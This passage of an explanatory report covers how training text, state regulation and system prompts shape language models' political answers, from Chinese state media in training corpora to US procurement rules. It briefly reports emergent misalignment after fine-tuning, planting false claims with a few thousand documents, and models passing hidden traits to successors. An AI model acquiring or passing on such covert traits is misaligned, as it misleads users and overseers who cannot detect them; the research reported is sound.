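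Developers rarely know how much of the effect of narrow training will carry over to other subjects, and it may be very little. OpenAI trained a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems, but this made little difference in realistic tests. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on such documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment when they later fine-tuned it on risky advice.

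Narrow training can also improve behaviour outside its subject in the ways developers intend. Training Claude on advice about users' dilemmas improved its own conduct, and Li and colleagues got models to extend a preference about cheese to art and transport. In both cases, the training data explained the values behind the behaviour, which leaves fewer rules that fit the examples. That may be why the training generalised as intended, though neither experiment fully isolates the effect of the explanations.

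A few hundred harmless examples can repair a model's conduct everywhere, while carefully designed alignment training can fail to carry over to new situations. One possible reason is that the repaired models had already been through extensive safety training, as Askin and colleagues point out. The harmless examples may only have had to restore a character the models still had, and the insecure code may likewise have brought out one that pretraining had supplied. Teaching a model a new character, or good conduct in situations unlike any in its training, is probably much harder. One way to test this would be to try the same repair on misaligned base models, which have had no safety training.

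## How have governments and companies steered models by these means?

Governments can influence a model without giving its developer any instructions, because developers train on web pages and governments affect what those pages contain. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) that this already happens to commercial models. They present six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 countries. They say the influence has so far been mostly unintentional.

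### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues started with text that Chinese authorities had written or approved: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for documents containing the same sequences of words.

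About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese total and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. The ratio falls to 12 if copies of Wikipedia text on other sites are included, which is probably a fairer comparison because the 3.1 million also include copies. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched.

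Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the state's text. Labelling documents with their web addresses wouldn't help much either, because the address usually doesn't show where the wording came from.

Commercial developers keep their training text secret, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They chose 1,000 20-word phrases that were distinctive of state media and gave the models the first ten words of each. Several GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on such text, but it doesn't show how much was used or whether it affected the opinions in their output.

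To measure an effect, Waight and colleagues had to change the training text themselves. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news covering similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same post-training in English. They used GPT-4o to compare the three models' answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a model trained without the Chinese text.

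After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had smaller effects in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages called it an autocracy.

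This is the only one of the six studies that shows a causal effect of state media on a model. The comparison with unscripted news suggests that the government's wording matters as well as the subject. But the articles came late in the model's training, with little other Chinese text to contradict them, much as in the experiments that planted a false claim with a few thousand documents. A commercial model is trained on the same articles among trillions of other tokens, so the effect could be much smaller.

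The effect of the scripted articles was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages whose writing systems have less in common with Chinese. If state media influences commercial models in the same way, those models' answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, which the researchers had translated to hide the original language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions. When a language model judged the answers, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party gave similar results.

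These comparisons show that the language of a question affects the answer, but they can't show that state media is the reason. Even Chinese text written without official influence may be more favourable to China than English text is.

The study of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, is also correlational. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. Such countries differ from freer ones in many other ways, but the pattern was specific to questions about the country itself, and it remained when the researchers compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. They ran their main tests on models from 2023 and 2024, but report that the newest models available at publication gave similar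 results in the tests of memorisation, language and the 37 countries.

### China's rules for its own models

Chinese developers also have to follow direct instructions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the government's measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and not produce content that, for example, incites people to overturn the socialist system. Any service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

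A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets more detailed requirements for training. Before collecting text from a source, a developer must check a sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer can't use the source. After collection, the developer must check another sample and filter all the text before training on it.

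For post-training, the standard suggests writing questions that provoke risky answers and fine-tuning the model on examples people have labelled for safety. At least 90% of a sample of the model's outputs must be free of the 31 listed risks. Because the standard defines these outputs as unprocessed text, a developer can't meet the target just by filtering them.

The standard also limits refusals. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others. The standard's American translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its tougher parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how often they release new models.

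Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five from other countries 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about protests and dissidents. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8%.

Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

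Decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese web, so a model could lack information about them even if its developer had no wish to censor it. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in English. The models refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics.

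Both results suggest that the developers restricted the answers on purpose. Similarly, Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. Still, Pan and Xu warn that their observational study can't prove that regulation caused the difference they found.

It is harder to tell which part of a system is responsible. A company can train a model to refuse certain questions, or block those questions before they reach the model. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) studied Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own use, and found that some still gave answers in line with Chinese political orthodoxy. A filter on the original company's website can't have caused this, so at least part of the slant must be in the models' parameters. The finding doesn't show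 whether it came from pretraining or post-training.

Developers probably use several methods at once. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign during which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and two other companies improved the software that recognises and blocks political content.

### Grok and the difference between a prompt and retraining

A company can also change its model's answers by rewriting the system prompt, which requires no training. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up South Africa's racial politics in unrelated conversations. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change to the software behind Grok's replies had caused this. The company said someone had altered the prompt without authorisation.

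The next month, Musk said that Grok would rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. In October xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes.

A new prompt takes effect immediately, and the company can reverse it just as quickly because the model's parameters stay the same. Retraining takes far longer, but its effects remain when the prompt changes. Retraining on the rewritten text would also be riskier if that text contained mistakes, because a single author tends to repeat the same ones, and a model is more likely to learn consistent errors than scattered ones. If Grok wrote text for its own successor, it might also pass on traits that no reader could find in the text, as models did in experiments by Cloud and colleagues.

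Musk's announcement and Grokipedia's existence don't establish that xAI carried out the plan or that Grok learned from Grokipedia. Even a measured shift in Grok's political answers could come from a new prompt instead of new training. A better test would be to ask the old and new models the same questions with identical prompts, but researchers can do this only if xAI keeps both versions available and lets them control the prompt.

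Other companies say they aim for political balance. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of even-handedness, according to Fortune (2026). A company that writes both the training data and the test also decides what counts as balanced, so the score is of little use to someone who disagrees with its definition.

### The US policy on "truth-seeking" models

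On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

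The neutrality principle also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, so it applies only to federal purchases, whereas China's rules cover services offered to the public.

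Detailed guidance followed in December 2025, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents, such as a summary of the model's training and known risks, and for a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask about the following:

- training that affects factual accuracy
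- system prompts and content filters
- tests for political bias
- training outside the United States
- changes made to satisfy foreign governments

The guidance tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's parameters where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

Agencies have since put the principles into their contracts in different ways. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for including them in its purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, went through two drafts of a standard clause. The June draft dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but kept the ban on favouring ideological dogmas, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies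 that objected, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The current version of the GSA's AI acquisition policy became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful.

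The Pentagon kept the original principles. In a memo of 20 October, it called compliance mandatory and provided contract language that officials can adapt (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that appears to violate the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The order remains in force, but its requirements for a company now depend partly on which agency is buying.

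### Should governments set a standard of neutrality?

The administration argues that ideology makes models less accurate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says the order protects Americans from biased outputs that come "at the cost of accuracy". One of the order's three examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in images. This resembles Google's Gemini, which stopped generating images of people in 2024 after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. The problem was real, but two of the three examples concern images, and the order's rules cover models that write text.

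Any buyer can reasonably ask for accurate answers, and a government that uses models to inform the public has more reason than most to do so. The requirement that models acknowledge uncertainty could also reduce hallucination by giving developers a reason not to reward guessing. Some critics support part of the policy. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias".

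In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), McSherry objects that nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most of the neutrality wording, saying the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

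Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, considers the new clause much less harmful than the drafts. But he thinks even the terms "accuracy" and "objectivity" leave officials some room to pressure companies for political reasons.

The two principles can also conflict. A developer might train a model for accuracy and find that the model leans left, as Fulay and colleagues found with reward models trained on facts. An official could call the lean ideological, but the developer might have to deliberately build in a political judgement to remove it, which the order forbids. Disclosure avoids some of this difficulty because a company can explain its choice without having to prove that the choice is neutral.

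The neutrality principle also covers only what developers do intentionally. A model that absorbed a foreign government's views from its training text wouldn't violate the principle, though it might violate the requirement to be truthful. The most useful part of the guidance for this kind of influence may be a brief note that agencies will sometimes need to compare a model's performance across languages.

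### What can outsiders verify?

Anyone with access to a model can test its answers for slant, but tracing the cause is much harder. The memorisation test can show that a model learned from a particular kind of text, but it can't rule that out, because models memorise only a small part of their training text, mostly phrases that occur many times. The test also doesn't show what proportion of the corpus that kind of text made up.

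Rewards are even harder to study from outside. They leave no distinctive phrases to recover, and a preference that came from a reward can look the same as one that came from the corpus. If a company releases both a base model and the finished assistant, researchers can compare them to see the overall effect of post-training. If the parameters are downloadable, they can also run the model without the company's system prompt or filters. For a model available only through a company's website, they usually can't separate any of these influences.

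Federal agencies can ask for more than the public can, but they mostly receive the seller's description of the training. The June draft of the GSA clause explicitly exempted parameters and trade secrets from disclosure. Agencies can independently check a model's answers for bias and accuracy with automated tests, but these tests can't show whether a developer built in a judgement intentionally, which is the criterion in the order's neutrality principle.

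Companies could also make the influence harder to detect without removing it. Waight and colleagues point out that a developer could translate every question into another language before the model answers it. The gap between Chinese and English answers would then disappear, but state media could still affect both.

Publishing the corpus would allow a much better test. Researchers could remove the documents that match state media, train a second model on the rest, and compare the two models' answers. This would be expensive but possible in principle for fully open models such as K2-Horizon. For the most widely used commercial models, only the developers can run it.
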